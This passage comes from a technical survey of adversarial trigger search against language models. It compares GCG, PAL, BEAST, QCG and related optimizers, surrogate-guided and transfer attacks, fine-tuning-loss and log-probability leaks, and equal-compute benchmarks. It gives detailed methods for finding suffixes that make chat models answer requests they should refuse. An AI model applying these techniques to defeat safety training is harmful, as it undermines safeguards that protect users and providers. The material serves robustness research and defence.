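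Joining parts of two parent triggers works well if one has a good first half and the other a good second half, but it works badly if the effect of a token depends on tokens in the other half. For example, if the loss is low only when the two tokens match, AA and BB can both be good triggers. Crossing them gives AB or BA, and both have a higher loss than either parent.

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic et al., 2024) tested an existing genetic attack, AutoDAN, on 574 strings that Vicuna 7B had to reproduce exactly. One variant succeeded on a single string and the other on none. This is weak evidence against genetic search in general, because AutoDAN's designers had aimed for a looser goal than exact reproduction, and its default settings allowed only about as many queries as 128 steps of the paper's own method.

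Ben-Tov and Sharif call this method QCG. It keeps a buffer of the best triggers it has found but not yet explored. At each step, it takes the best trigger from the buffer, makes many random single-token changes to it, and tests the results. Any result that beats the worst trigger in the buffer replaces it. Hayase and colleagues' main version uses a surrogate model to discard most candidates before the target model scores the rest. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version has no surrogate. It keeps a buffer of 128 triggers and scores all 1,024 candidates per step on the target model.

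The buffer lets the search continue from other triggers when exploring the best one doesn't lower the loss. In the earlier three-token example, AAA had a loss of 1.0, any trigger with one B had 1.5, any trigger with two had 2.0, and BBB had 0.2. GCG kept returning to AAA. A search with a four-trigger buffer explores AAA, then the three triggers with one B, and then one with two Bs, from which it reaches BBB.

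This assumes that the search removes each trigger from the buffer after exploring it and doesn't add it back. Hayase and colleagues describe the buffer as holding unexplored triggers, but their pseudocode leaves out the removal. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would keep exploring the best trigger until it found a better one, and would never explore the others.

The buffer can also save queries. The token-forcing loss is a sum of nonnegative terms, so if the loss on the first few target tokens already exceeds the total loss of the worst trigger in the buffer, the search can reject the candidate without scoring the rest. Hayase and colleagues found that this reduced the total cost by about 30%. The saving applies only when the searcher pays to score each target token separately.

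They also developed a search that needs no surrogate. It tries one random token at each position, finds the replacement that lowers the loss most, and then tries more tokens at that position only. GCG, by contrast, usually spreads 512 candidates across all positions, or about 26 per position for a 20-token trigger. One random token gives only a rough estimate of how much changing a position can help, but AutoPrompt chooses its position without testing any.

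### Beam search over the model's own predictions

With Ben-Tov and Sharif's settings, BEAST keeps 15 partial triggers and draws 15 possible next tokens for each from the model's predictions. It computes the loss of all 225 extended triggers, keeps the best 15, and repeats this until the triggers are 20 tokens long.

BEAST needs the loss and the next-token probabilities for each partial trigger, and one forward pass can supply both. Classifiers don't predict a next token, so Howe and colleagues drew tokens from a small language model and used the classifier only for the loss.

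BEAST runs for twenty steps with 225 candidates each, or about 4,500 loss evaluations, compared with 256,000 in a standard GCG run. It then stops, even if more computation is available. It also never revises a token, although it chooses each one before the later ones exist.

Cardoso and colleagues compared BEAST with GCG on 486 features inside Gemma 2 2B, looking for inputs that strongly activate each feature. They ran BEAST with a much wider beam, keeping 128 partial prompts and trying 32 continuations of each. GCG found the stronger input for 56.4% of the features. It did better in the early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones.

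GCG and BEAST often failed on different features, so combining them might help. Cardoso and colleagues' optimizer, ADAPT, starts with a beam search that can also insert tokens in the middle of the prompt. It then revises the results, choosing some replacements with gradients and others from the model's predictions. ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of the features and BEAST on 84.0%. It also keeps separate groups of prompts to preserve variety, so the combination may not account for all of the improvement.

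The table lists what each search has to read from the model for every candidate.

| Search | Output needed | Source of new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random tokens | Success or failure | Random draw |
| Random search | Loss | Random draw, in blocks |
| Genetic search | Loss | Other triggers and random changes |
| QCG without a surrogate | Loss | Random draw, one token at a time |
| RAL | Loss for given token ids | Random draw, one token at a time |
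| BEAST | Loss and next-token probabilities | The model's predictions |

### The same search with and without gradients

Pandya and colleagues compared GCG with and without gradients on models trained to resist planted instructions. They inserted an instruction to print one fixed word into each of 50 examples and optimized 20 tokens after the instruction. Both versions started from the same random trigger and ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step. The version with gradients drew its candidates from the 256 tokens with the best gradients at each position, and the version without drew them from 256 random tokens. Both then computed the exact loss of every candidate and moved to the best one.

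Although the average loss curves were nearly the same, single runs often differed greatly, and neither version was consistently better. Pandya and colleagues repeated the comparison up to five times per example, with a new starting trigger each time, and averaged the difference in the best loss. As they averaged over more runs, the standard deviation of this difference across examples fell from 8.4 to 2.5. The final mean difference was −0.2, slightly in favour of the guided version.

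This result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the gradient. With 50 examples and a standard deviation of 2.5, the uncertainty in the mean is about 0.7 in either direction. The gradient could have lowered the final loss by as much as 0.9, which would make the target about 2.5 times as likely, or it could have raised the loss slightly. Still, the experiment shows that a search without gradients can work about as well as GCG, at least on these specially trained models.

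(Pandya and colleagues give the number of possible 25-token triggers as 2^450. With their vocabulary of 100,000, the correct figure is 100,000^25, or about 2^415. The error doesn't affect the experiment.)

Hayase and colleagues made a similar comparison on Vicuna 7B and found that the gradient helped. They compared the original GCG with a modified version that chooses one position before testing more tokens there. With gradients, the modified version needed about half as many loss queries as the original to reach the same success rate. With random tokens, it still beat the original by about 30%, so choosing a better position more than made up for losing the gradient. By these figures, removing the gradient from the modified search raised the number of queries by roughly 40% to 50%.

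RAL gives similar evidence. It runs PAL's variant of GCG with random numbers in place of the gradient, so its shortlist is a random selection of tokens from the vocabulary. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of 14 optimizers under equal compute, RAL had an average rank of about 5 and GCG about 4.5. This difference wasn't statistically significant, as it was below the threshold of 1.48.

PAL, however, ranked about third. This version of PAL took its gradients from the target model, although PAL can also take them from a separate surrogate. PAL's lead over RAL is larger than 1.48, so it's unlikely to be chance. But PAL tested 128 candidates per step and RAL only 32. Under equal compute, RAL could take about four times as many steps, so PAL didn't test more triggers in total. Its lead could come from the gradient or from dividing its tests into fewer, larger steps.

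The comparison of RAL with GCG has the same problem. GCG tested 512 candidates before each change, while RAL tested 32, so RAL could make 16 changes with the same number of evaluations. RAL may have matched GCG because more frequent changes made up for the missing gradient. Running PAL and RAL with the same number of candidates per step would separate the two effects.

### Why gradients can be weak and still useful

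Replacing a token usually changes its embedding by a large amount, so a first-order estimate of the new loss is often wrong. Computing the actual loss lets the search reject bad candidates, whether they were chosen using gradients or at random.

Cardoso and colleagues measured how well the gradient ranks replacement tokens. They took prompts from GCG runs on 50 features and drew replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients. The replacements that raised the feature's activation were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks.

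But all of these tokens had already made a shortlist of less than half a percent of Gemma 2's vocabulary, which has about 256,000 tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among tokens with better gradient ranks. Even within the shortlist, the highest-ranked tokens supplied a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradient was poor at predicting which shortlisted tokens would help at all, but better at finding the few that would help a lot.

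The gradient ranking also made systematic errors. When Cardoso and colleagues drew replacements from the model's own predictions, some of the improvements came from tokens that the gradient had ranked near the bottom, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. A random search sometimes tests these tokens, but a search that strictly follows the gradient never would.

The gradient's usefulness also depends on the task. Its ranking of candidate tokens was much more informative in Su and colleagues' tests on retrievers, so random draws would be a poor substitute there.

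#### The number of candidates per step

Testing many candidates can hide the benefit of a gradient. For example, suppose that one random replacement in 100 lowers the loss, one in 1,000 lowers it a lot, and both kinds are three times as common on the gradient's shortlist. The table gives, for each kind, the chance that a batch contains at least one.

| Batch contains | Source of candidates | 32 candidates | 512 candidates |
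|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | Random | 28% | 99% |
| Any improvement | Gradient shortlist | 62% | Nearly 100% |
| A large improvement | Random | 3% | 40% |
| A large improvement | Gradient shortlist | 9% | 79% |

With 512 candidates, random search finds some improvement at almost every step, and using the gradient mainly helps to find large improvements. With 32 candidates, using the gradient more than doubles the chance of finding any improvement.

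Small batches can still suit a random search. In this example, one batch of 512 allows one change, while four or five of 16 random batches of 32 would contain an improvement. Each gain would usually be smaller, because the search picks the best of 32 candidates instead of the best of 512. RAL's result against GCG is consistent with this trade-off. However, the percentages here are invented, and in a real search the share of helpful replacements would fall as the trigger improved.

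#### Replacing the gradient with a prediction

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) provides further evidence that GCG doesn't need an accurate gradient. It replaces the backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the activations in one intermediate layer. To fit the formula for one set of requests, the researchers ran ordinary GCG on 80 of them and recorded the trigger at each step. They then added copies of these triggers with one token changed at random, which gave 16,640 training examples. The search uses the predicted gradient only to shortlist replacements, and still computes the exact loss before accepting one.

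The same paper tries predicted gradients on soft tokens. The attack takes ten steps along the predicted gradient, with no exact test to reject a bad step. The table compares success rates on requests that chat models should refuse.

| Model | GCG, true gradient | GCG, predicted gradient | Soft tokens, true gradient | Soft tokens, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 5.0% | 4.4% | 35.6% | 3.9% |
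| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |

GCG did about as well with the predicted gradient as with the true one. Attacks on soft tokens did far worse with the predicted gradient on all three models, probably because GCG can discard bad candidates, while errors on soft tokens build up from step to step. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two kinds of attack used separately fitted formulas and different settings.

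These results don't show that either gradient beats a random shortlist. The paper's random baseline draws one random trigger for each request and does no search. It succeeded far less often than GCG on Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, which shows only that searching helps. A fair test would give GCG random candidates and keep the exact evaluation, as Pandya and colleagues did.

Predicting the gradient made GCG 1.5 to 3 times as fast, so the backward pass must have taken between a third and two-thirds of the running time. With 512 candidates per step, its share should be much smaller, because a backward pass usually takes only about as long as two forward passes. The searches probably tested far fewer candidates, so the speed gain may not carry over to standard GCG. The method also still requires access to the model's internals, since fitting the formula requires true gradients and using it requires the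 model's activations.

Computing the gradient takes so little of the compute in a standard GCG step that even a weak ranking of candidate substitutions is useful to a searcher who has the model's parameters. The ranking would save the most when testing each candidate exactly is expensive, as it often is with a remote model, but in that case the searcher can't compute the target model's gradient.

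## Searching through a surrogate model or from text alone

A searcher who can't compute the target model's gradient can still compute a surrogate model's gradient. In transfer, the searcher runs the whole search on the surrogate, then tries the finished trigger on the target. In guidance, the searcher uses the surrogate to propose or filter candidates at every step and scores the remaining ones on the target.

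| Candidate | Loss on the surrogate | Loss on the target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| E | 3.5 | 2.9 |

Transfer selects A, which has a loss of 2.4 on the target. A guided search that sends the three candidates with the lowest surrogate losses to the target finds B, with three target queries instead of five. Transfer works only if the surrogate's best trigger is also good on the target, whereas guided search only needs a surrogate that ranks small changes better than chance, because it makes the final choice using losses measured on the target.

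### Guiding the search

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) adapts GCG to work this way. Each step computes the gradient on the surrogate, draws 128 candidates from the resulting shortlists, and keeps the 32 with the lowest surrogate losses. It then scores these 32 on the target, and the best becomes the next trigger. The search starts from a trigger already optimized on the surrogate.

Hayase and colleagues use no gradients. In one configuration, their method makes 8,192 random changes, scores them on the surrogate and passes 32 to the target. The surrogate needs only the text of each candidate, so the two models can have different tokenizers.

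For the filter to work, the surrogate and target models must agree on which small changes help. This is a weaker condition than the one Sitawarin and colleagues give, which is that the surrogate's loss should closely approximate the target's. Adding 5 to every surrogate loss would make the approximation poor but leave the ranking unchanged. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to improve the agreement by fine-tuning the surrogate on the target's replies during the search. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 42% with fine-tuning and 48% without it, a difference of three requests out of 50, so fine-tuning had no visible benefit there.

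There is better evidence that the guidance itself helps. RAL, which draws its candidates at random, succeeded on 26% of the same requests with the same limit of 25,000 target queries, 22 points below PAL. Some of that difference may come from PAL's optimized starting trigger rather than from the guidance at each step.

Filtering matters most when evaluating a candidate on the target model takes many queries. With the interface Sitawarin and colleagues assumed, an exact loss took up to two queries per target token. With an 18-token target and 32 candidates, one step could use 1,152 queries, so 25,000 queries would cover only 21 steps. They saved queries by dropping a candidate as soon as the model's reply departed from the target text. In the Oslo example, a trigger that produces "Für Oslo" would beat one that produces only "Für", whatever their full losses. This rule can therefore discard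 the candidate with the lowest loss. The early stopping of Hayase and colleagues avoids this by rejecting only candidates that are already worse than everything in the buffer.

Hayase and colleagues compared transfer and guidance directly on 574 strings, which the target had to reproduce exactly. The target was Vicuna 7B and the surrogate was Vicuna 13B. Replayed triggers never produced the string, but the guided search succeeded 38.8% of the time. The rate was 79.1% when Vicuna 7B served as its own surrogate, so using a closely related model instead roughly halved the success rate. Vicuna 13B was a good surrogate for the 33B version but a poor one for the 7B version, so models in the same family don't necessarily rank changes to a trigger alike.

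A surrogate model can also guide the search when it would be useless for transfer. A model without safety training has no refusals to overcome, so there is no reason to expect a trigger optimized on it to overcome refusals in other models. Hayase and colleagues could still use such a model to filter candidate changes, because its losses helped identify which ones made the target string more likely.

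### How well triggers transfer

Some early triggers also worked on models that were not used to find them. Those that Wallace and colleagues found in 2019 transferred to another inference model. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), triggers found on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, lowered the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier by 14% to 51%. The two classifiers were trained on the same film reviews and may have learned the same shortcuts. But the triggers also lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on different film reviews, by 18% to 34%.

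According to Hayase and colleagues, Zou and colleagues tested triggers from open Vicuna models on commercial chat models in 2023, with success rates from 2% to 66%. The higher rates led many people to believe that triggers transfer between models in general.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested this belief on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, where "universal" refers to transfer across models. They repeated the search on three of the surrogate sets that Zou and colleagues had used, with three triggers per set. For each trigger, they measured the share of 25 requests that drew a harmful reply and subtracted the share without the trigger. This is a good precaution, because some models comply anyway.

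Some triggers transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco 7B, but the average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained these three models for safety with preference optimization, which teaches a model from judgments about which of two replies is better. Triggers also failed on OpenChat 3.5, even without this training.

Using preference-trained models as surrogates didn't help. Triggers failed to transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. However, many of these triggers barely worked on the models they were optimized on. Those optimized on Llama 2 13B raised that model's rate of harmful replies by only 4 points on average. A trigger that fails on its own model is little evidence about transfer, so this part of the study is better evidence that GCG is weak on these models. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably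 find transferable triggers, not that none exist.

Similar behaviour on ordinary requests also does not reliably predict similar responses to triggers. Meade and colleagues trained the Llama 2 base model on replies from its chat version. Across five safety benchmarks, the trained model gave harmful replies to 0.2% of requests on average, compared with 0% for the chat version. Yet as a group, models aligned by fine-tuning on examples, including this kind of imitation, were much easier to find triggers for than preference-trained models.

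#### What successful triggers have in common

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that predict whether a trigger will work on a new request or model. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 requests on each of four open models, which gave 10,000 triggers per model. They then measured how each trigger shifts the model's activations along its refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

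Suppose each activation consists of two numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). A request alone produces the activation (3, 1), and adding a trigger changes it to (1, 2). The trigger has moved the activation by 2 against the refusal direction, a distance Ball and colleagues call its push, and by 1 at right angles to that direction.

Push was the best predictor overall. Each additional standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success on a new request by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and 35 on Llama 2, with the other two models in between. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation. These figures need some caution because the group measured push at the end of the instruction, just before the reply. A large push at that point nearly amounts to a failed refusal, so it may describe success more than explain it.

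Ball and colleagues also added a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. Four of the six weights they tried raised the success rate, and two lowered it. The best weight raised it from 1.4% to 2.1%, a small gain. They tested on new requests but not on new models.

Triggers from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than triggers from Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues describe this as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. Qwen may simply be the easier target, since triggers found on Qwen also worked on many other requests to Qwen. Telling these explanations apart requires testing triggers from several surrogates on the same targets. *Snare* includes such a comparison with three surrogates, and triggers from Llama 3 8B transferred best.

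In the same paper, triggers found on a base model had almost no effect on a copy with a small set of added weights, and triggers found on the copy had almost no effect on the base model. Sharing an architecture and nearly all parameters was not enough for transfer. But the added weights were a defence designed to disrupt trigger search, so ordinary fine-tuning may reduce transfer much less. Most of the models in these transfer studies are small and came out in 2023 or 2024, so the reported success rates are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

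### Why several surrogates might help

A trigger optimized on one model can rely on that model's quirks, just as a trigger optimized on one template can rely on an odd word beside the trigger slot. Requiring triggers to work on a second model removes many that rely on quirks of the first.

Suppose that 10% of the triggers that work on model A exploit a weakness common to all models, and the other 90% exploit a quirk of A. If 5% of the quirk-based triggers also work on model B, then 14.5% of A's triggers work on both models (10% plus 4.5%), and 69% of those exploit the common weakness. Keeping only the triggers that work on both models therefore raises the share that transfer widely from 10% to 69%. But if B is closely related to A, and 80% of the quirk-based triggers also work on it, then 82% of A's triggers work on both, and only 12% of those exploit the common weakness.

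This may be why larger sets of surrogates did not transfer reliably for Meade and colleagues. Their largest set contained two Vicuna and two Guanaco models, all derived from the first Llama models. A more varied set should filter out more quirks, but it leaves fewer triggers to find. When the group optimized on Llama 2 7B and 13B together, two of the three triggers got no harmful replies from either model on the test requests.

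Work on image classifiers provides indirect support. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a source model to agree with the predictions of an independently trained model. Adversarial images optimized on the fine-tuned source then transferred better to other classifiers. Training for agreement may have removed some of the source's quirks. The size of the benefit may be different for tokens than for images.

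Optimizing a trigger on many requests may also help it transfer to another model. Bahrami Karkevandi, Vishwamitra and Najafirad (2024), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?*, optimized a separate trigger for each of 100 requests on Vicuna 7B and replayed them on Mistral 7B. These triggers succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Mistral. A single trigger optimized on all 100 requests succeeded on 100% to Vicuna and 88% to Mistral. However, success meant only that the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, and the paper gives no rate for Mistral without a trigger.

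### Searching from replies alone

When the target returns only text, the searcher has to compute a score from the reply. A pass-or-fail score cannot guide the search until a trigger works, because every earlier candidate scores zero. Li and colleagues call this feedback sparse.

Occasional successes can also mislead the search. If 100 candidates each work 5% of the time and the searcher samples one reply for each, about five will look perfect despite being no better than the rest. Retesting them exposes most of these false winners but takes more queries. Averaging over templates also helps, because a pass-or-fail judge on 50 templates gives 51 possible scores instead of two. The scores still give the search no direction while every template fails.

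#### Learning to write triggers

Bahrami Karkevandi and colleagues use a small version of GPT-2 as a surrogate that writes triggers instead of scoring them. They first train it to reproduce triggers that GCG found on Vicuna, then adapt it to Mistral by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the surrogate proposes triggers, Mistral replies to requests that contain them, and training makes the surrogate more likely to produce triggers that earn high rewards.

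The reward is the embedding similarity between Mistral's reply and a reference sentence that agrees to the request, so it can rise before the reply counts as a success. For example, if the goal is an answer in German, a reply with one German sentence could earn more than one entirely in English, though a strict judge would fail both. But the reward has the same weakness as token forcing, because a reply can resemble the reference without doing what the searcher wants.

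After 10,000 training steps, the method succeeded on 91% of 400 held-out requests, compared with 87% for the single trigger replayed from Vicuna, a difference of 16 requests by the same weak measure of success. The comparison also favours the new method, since the replayed trigger was found without using Mistral's replies. A fairer baseline would use the same number of queries to test many replayed triggers and keep the best.

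#### Sampling with a learned score

Li and colleagues replace the target's replies with a score learned from a surrogate. They recorded the surrogate's activations on 20,000 prompts and trained a small classifier to predict which prompts would succeed. The search then changes one token at a time, using replacements from BERT, and computes an energy from the classifier's output. When BERT assigns the old and new tokens equal probability, the search always accepts a change that lowers the energy and accepts a rise of 1 with probability e^(−1), or 37%, so it can leave a local minimum.

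The definition of the energy has a serious flaw, however:

E = −log(exp(f_0) + exp(f_1))

Here f_0 and f_1 are the classifier's logits for failure and success. A prompt with logits of 5 and 0 has an energy of −5.01, and one with logits of 0 and 3 has an energy of −3.05. The search would select the first prompt, even though the classifier confidently predicts that it will fail, because the energy is low whenever either logit is high.

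Li and colleagues still report an average success rate of 49.6% on five models, two of which also served as surrogates. Their program may use a different score, or much of the success may come from the human-written prompts that the search starts from. The search makes only about as many proposals as the prompt has tokens, so it has few chances to improve on those prompts.

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, sample from the model itself, but only once. They study small transformers trained on sequences from simple random processes. One process picks a coin with an unknown bias and tosses it repeatedly. A model trained on these sequences learns to infer the coin's bias from the tosses in its prompt, so a searcher who wants the model to produce more heads should look for a prompt that suggests a coin biased towards heads.

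The method samples many long sequences from the model without a prompt and estimates one coin's bias from each. Suppose it finds two coins, which land heads 90% and 30% of the time. A prompt of six heads has a probability of 0.9^6 ≈ 0.53 under the first coin and 0.3^6 ≈ 0.0007 under the second. After this prompt, the model should assign almost all its probability to the first coin and predict heads about 90% of the time, compared with 60% if it gave the two coins equal probability. The optimizer can do these calculations without running the model again and reuse the sampled coins for any other goal.

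A basic version of the method scores each sampled coin by one simulated continuation, which is noisy. A second version removes the noise by calculating the exact average, which is possible because the coin's rule is so simple. In Baker and colleagues' comparisons, their methods did much better than GCG with six-token prompts on one process, while GCG was as good or better on the coin process and on one of the tasks with 50-token prompts. The approach avoids sparse feedback by using a compact description of everything the model might infer from a prompt, but no such description is available for a large language model.

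### Signals that an interface leaks

An interface can provide information useful for trigger search even if it was built for another purpose. Many providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples and report a training loss so customers can see whether training is working. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) showed that the losses reported by one commercial service, though noisy, could guide a search to triggers that worked in most of their tests. They notified the provider in November 2024, and it restricted some of the training settings in April 2025.

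The training loss in a model-training service measures how well a model predicts the replies in a customer's data. It is closely related to the token-forcing loss used in attacks. A security review that covers only the text-generation interface would miss this connection. The review should include every reported number that depends on the probability the model assigns to user-supplied text, and consider what someone could learn by combining these numbers.

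Returning less exact numbers hinders the search only if the error is large compared with the differences between triggers. Hayase and colleagues scored the same trigger 1,000 times on a commercial service and found that the loss varied with a standard deviation of 0.068. The losses of the best and worst triggers in their buffer typically differed by at least 3, so this natural noise hardly affected the search. A searcher can also reduce independent noise tenfold by averaging 100 readings.

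Stronger restrictions affect legitimate customers. Labunets and colleagues point out that developers need detailed losses and control over the training settings to fine-tune a model well. They also say the provider couldn't distinguish their training jobs from ordinary ones, so it would be hard to restrict only the suspicious jobs.

### What withholding signals achieves

Withholding a signal often makes a search harder without stopping it. In September 2023, OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for text supplied in the prompt. Hayase and colleagues could still reconstruct the values from other features, at a higher cost. A further change in March 2024 blocked that method but left a much more expensive one available. Kaneko and Baldwin measured a roughly tenfold rise in queries without logits, which can be a real obstacle if queries cost money or the provider looks for long runs of similar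 requests.

The protection doesn't stop transfer attacks, which need nothing from the target during the search. A provider that makes its model less like the open ones may block transfer but still allow a search through its own interface, as Hayase and colleagues stress. Even if both routes are blocked, an attacker can use methods in which a language model reads the target's replies and revises the prompt. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that PAL can't run on an interface without log-probabilities or adjustable logits, but note that removing these features makes the interface considerably less useful.

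A company that uses a model to sort customer messages can use log-probabilities to see when the model rated "complaint" only slightly above "question", and pass those messages to a person. Without log-probabilities, it has to sample several answers to each message, which costs more, or ask the model how sure it is, which may be less reliable. Outside researchers can no longer detect a small change in a model's behaviour before it appears in the text. They also lose the signals that make robustness tests practical, so a failed search is weaker evidence that the model is robust. A provider could give approved testers fuller access, but the public would then depend on the provider's choice of testers.

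## Comparing optimizers under equal compute

Someone with full access to a model can run almost any of these optimizers, but published success rates are a poor guide to which one is best. Five of the studies discussed so far ran plain GCG on Llama 2 7B, and it succeeded on 17%, 32%, 40%, 52% and 54% of requests. A new optimizer that succeeds on half of requests could look like a major advance or no advance at all, depending on which of these results it is compared with.

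The studies used different requests, target strings and rules for judging success. Many papers also change several parts of the method at once, as TAO did with its new ranking and new loss, so a gain may have little to do with the search. Two papers that name the same baseline may also have run different code, because the available implementations are fragmented and often buggy, according to *AdversariaLLM*.

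*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that success rates can be compared if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. One common mismatch is in the number of attempts. If each attempt works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of 50 will work about 92% of the time. A paper that counts a success when any of 50 attempts works would therefore report 92% for a trigger that would get 5% in a paper that counts each attempt separately. A larger sample doesn't help, because the two rates measure different things. The paper likens such mismatches to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one.

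Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid much of this by giving every optimizer the same loss, targets and compute budget. They rank optimizers mainly by the loss they reach, so no judge model affects the ranking.

### Counting computation

Both benchmarks measure computation in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, using an approximation that *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) had applied to attacks:

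forward pass = 2N(i + o), backward pass = 4N(i + o)

N is the number of parameters outside the embedding table, and i and o are the numbers of input and output tokens. With 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens in total, a forward pass takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOPs and a backward pass takes twice as many.

A gradient needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which together are equivalent to three forward passes. A GCG step with 512 candidates therefore takes as much computation as 515 forward passes, while a PEZ step takes as much as three. If a study ran both for 500 steps, GCG would get about 170 times as much computation.

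*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) shows how much the stopping point can matter. When optimizers tried to recover the prompt behind a picture, GCG and random search improved quickly and ended up close together. PEZ improved more slowly at first but passed both within its first 100 steps, out of 3,000. Those 100 steps take less computation than a single standard GCG step. (None of the optimizers came as close to the original prompt as an ordinary captioning model, which simply described the picture.)

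Running time is a worse measure than FLOPs because it depends on how well the program is written, so a better implementation can look like a better algorithm. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their version of GCG with nanoGCG, a popular implementation, in 45 pairs of runs with the same settings. The average final losses were nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.63, but a run took about 60 minutes with their version and 149 with nanoGCG.

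FLOP counts also ignore how much of the work a GPU can do in parallel. A GPU can score 512 candidates at once, but 16 steps of 32 candidates must run one after another. An optimizer that takes many small steps can therefore take longer for the same number of FLOPs.

### Fourteen optimizers on ordinary targets

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimizers on four open models (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B). For each model, they ran every optimizer on 15 requests that chat models should refuse, with three random seeds per request. All the optimizers searched for a 20-token suffix, minimised the token-forcing loss on the same targets, and could use up to 3 × 10^17 FLOPs per run, roughly what one GCG run takes with its original settings.

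Each combination of model, request and seed is one task. On each task, the optimizer with the lowest loss gets rank 1 and the one with the highest gets rank 14. An optimizer's mean rank is its average rank over all 180 tasks. If all 14 optimizers were equally good, each would have a mean rank of about 7.5.

Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on four embedding models, where the trigger had to move a passage's embedding close to those of a set of search queries. The table gives the mean ranks of the three leading optimizers. Two optimizers differ significantly if the gap between their mean ranks exceeds the critical difference.

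| | Language models | Embedding models |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | about 3 | 2.31 |
| MAC | about 3.5 | 2.48 |
| GCG | about 4.5 | 3.14 |
| Critical difference | 1.48 | 2.03 |

On language models, only PAL significantly outperformed GCG. GCG's lead over the gradient-free RAL was well below the critical difference, so it was not significant. The beam searches BEAST and AdvDecoding did worse than most of the other optimizers, as did GBDA and PEZ. HotFlip did significantly worse than every other optimizer.

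PAL's lead over GCG is only just large enough to be significant. The critical difference treats the 180 tasks as independent, but they come in groups of three that share a model and a request and differ only in the seed. Counting each group as one task would raise the critical difference to about 2.6, well above PAL's lead. But the test also corrects for comparing all 91 pairs of optimizers. If Ben-Tov and Sharif had planned to test only PAL against GCG, a gap of about 0.9 would have been enough with 180 tasks. PAL is probably better than GCG in this setting, but the evidence is weaker than the word "significantly" suggests. On embedding models, PAL's lead of 0.83 was not significant.

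Mean ranks also hide the size of a win, since beating another optimizer's loss by 0.01 gives the same rank as beating it by 1. They depend on which other optimizers are in the comparison. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added a fifteenth optimizer to the embedding benchmark, MAC's mean rank worsened from 2.48 to 3.16, only because the new optimizer beat it on about two-thirds of the tasks.

#### How far the ranking carries over

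Ben-Tov and Sharif compared rankings of the optimizers using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking by loss correlated at 0.90 with the ranking by a judge model's scores for the replies, and at 0.96 with the ranking by how closely the replies matched the target strings. The ranking on language models correlated at 0.94 with the ranking on embedding models.

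These correlations are high partly because the weak optimizers are consistently weak. With 14 optimizers, reversing the order of the top five still gives a correlation of 0.91. A correlation of 0.90 is good evidence that optimizers with low losses succeed more often, but it doesn't show that the one with the lowest loss succeeds most often. The embedding benchmark gives better evidence about the top places, because PAL, MAC and GCG came first, second and third there too.

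The ranking is less stable at smaller compute budgets. Its correlation with the final ranking was 0.98 at a third of the full budget, 0.91 at a tenth, and only 0.58 at a thirtieth (10^16 FLOPs).

A rough calculation suggests why. On a model with 8 billion parameters and a total of 60 input and target tokens, 10^16 FLOPs are enough for about 10,400 forward passes. The table shows how many steps each of five optimizers could take with that budget.

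| Optimizer | Candidates per step | Steps with 10^16 FLOPs | Steps with 3 × 10^17 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCG | 1,024 | 10 | 300 |
| GCG | 512 | 20 | 600 |
| MAC | 256 | 40 | 1,200 |
| PAL | 128 | 80 | 2,400 |
| RAL | 32 | 330 | 9,800 |

GCG starts with 20 random tokens and replaces one per step, so at the smallest budget it could barely replace each token once. BEAST needs only about 4,500 evaluations to finish a trigger. The beam searches ranked higher at small budgets than at the full budget, because they reach a low loss quickly and then stop improving. PAL came first at every budget, and MAC was always in the top three. PAL is therefore a fairly safe choice for someone with little compute, but the rest of the full-budget ranking is less reliable at small budgets.

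#### Settings and early stopping

The target model served as PAL's surrogate, so the result shows how PAL performs as an optimizer with full access. It provides little evidence of how well PAL would work with a different surrogate.

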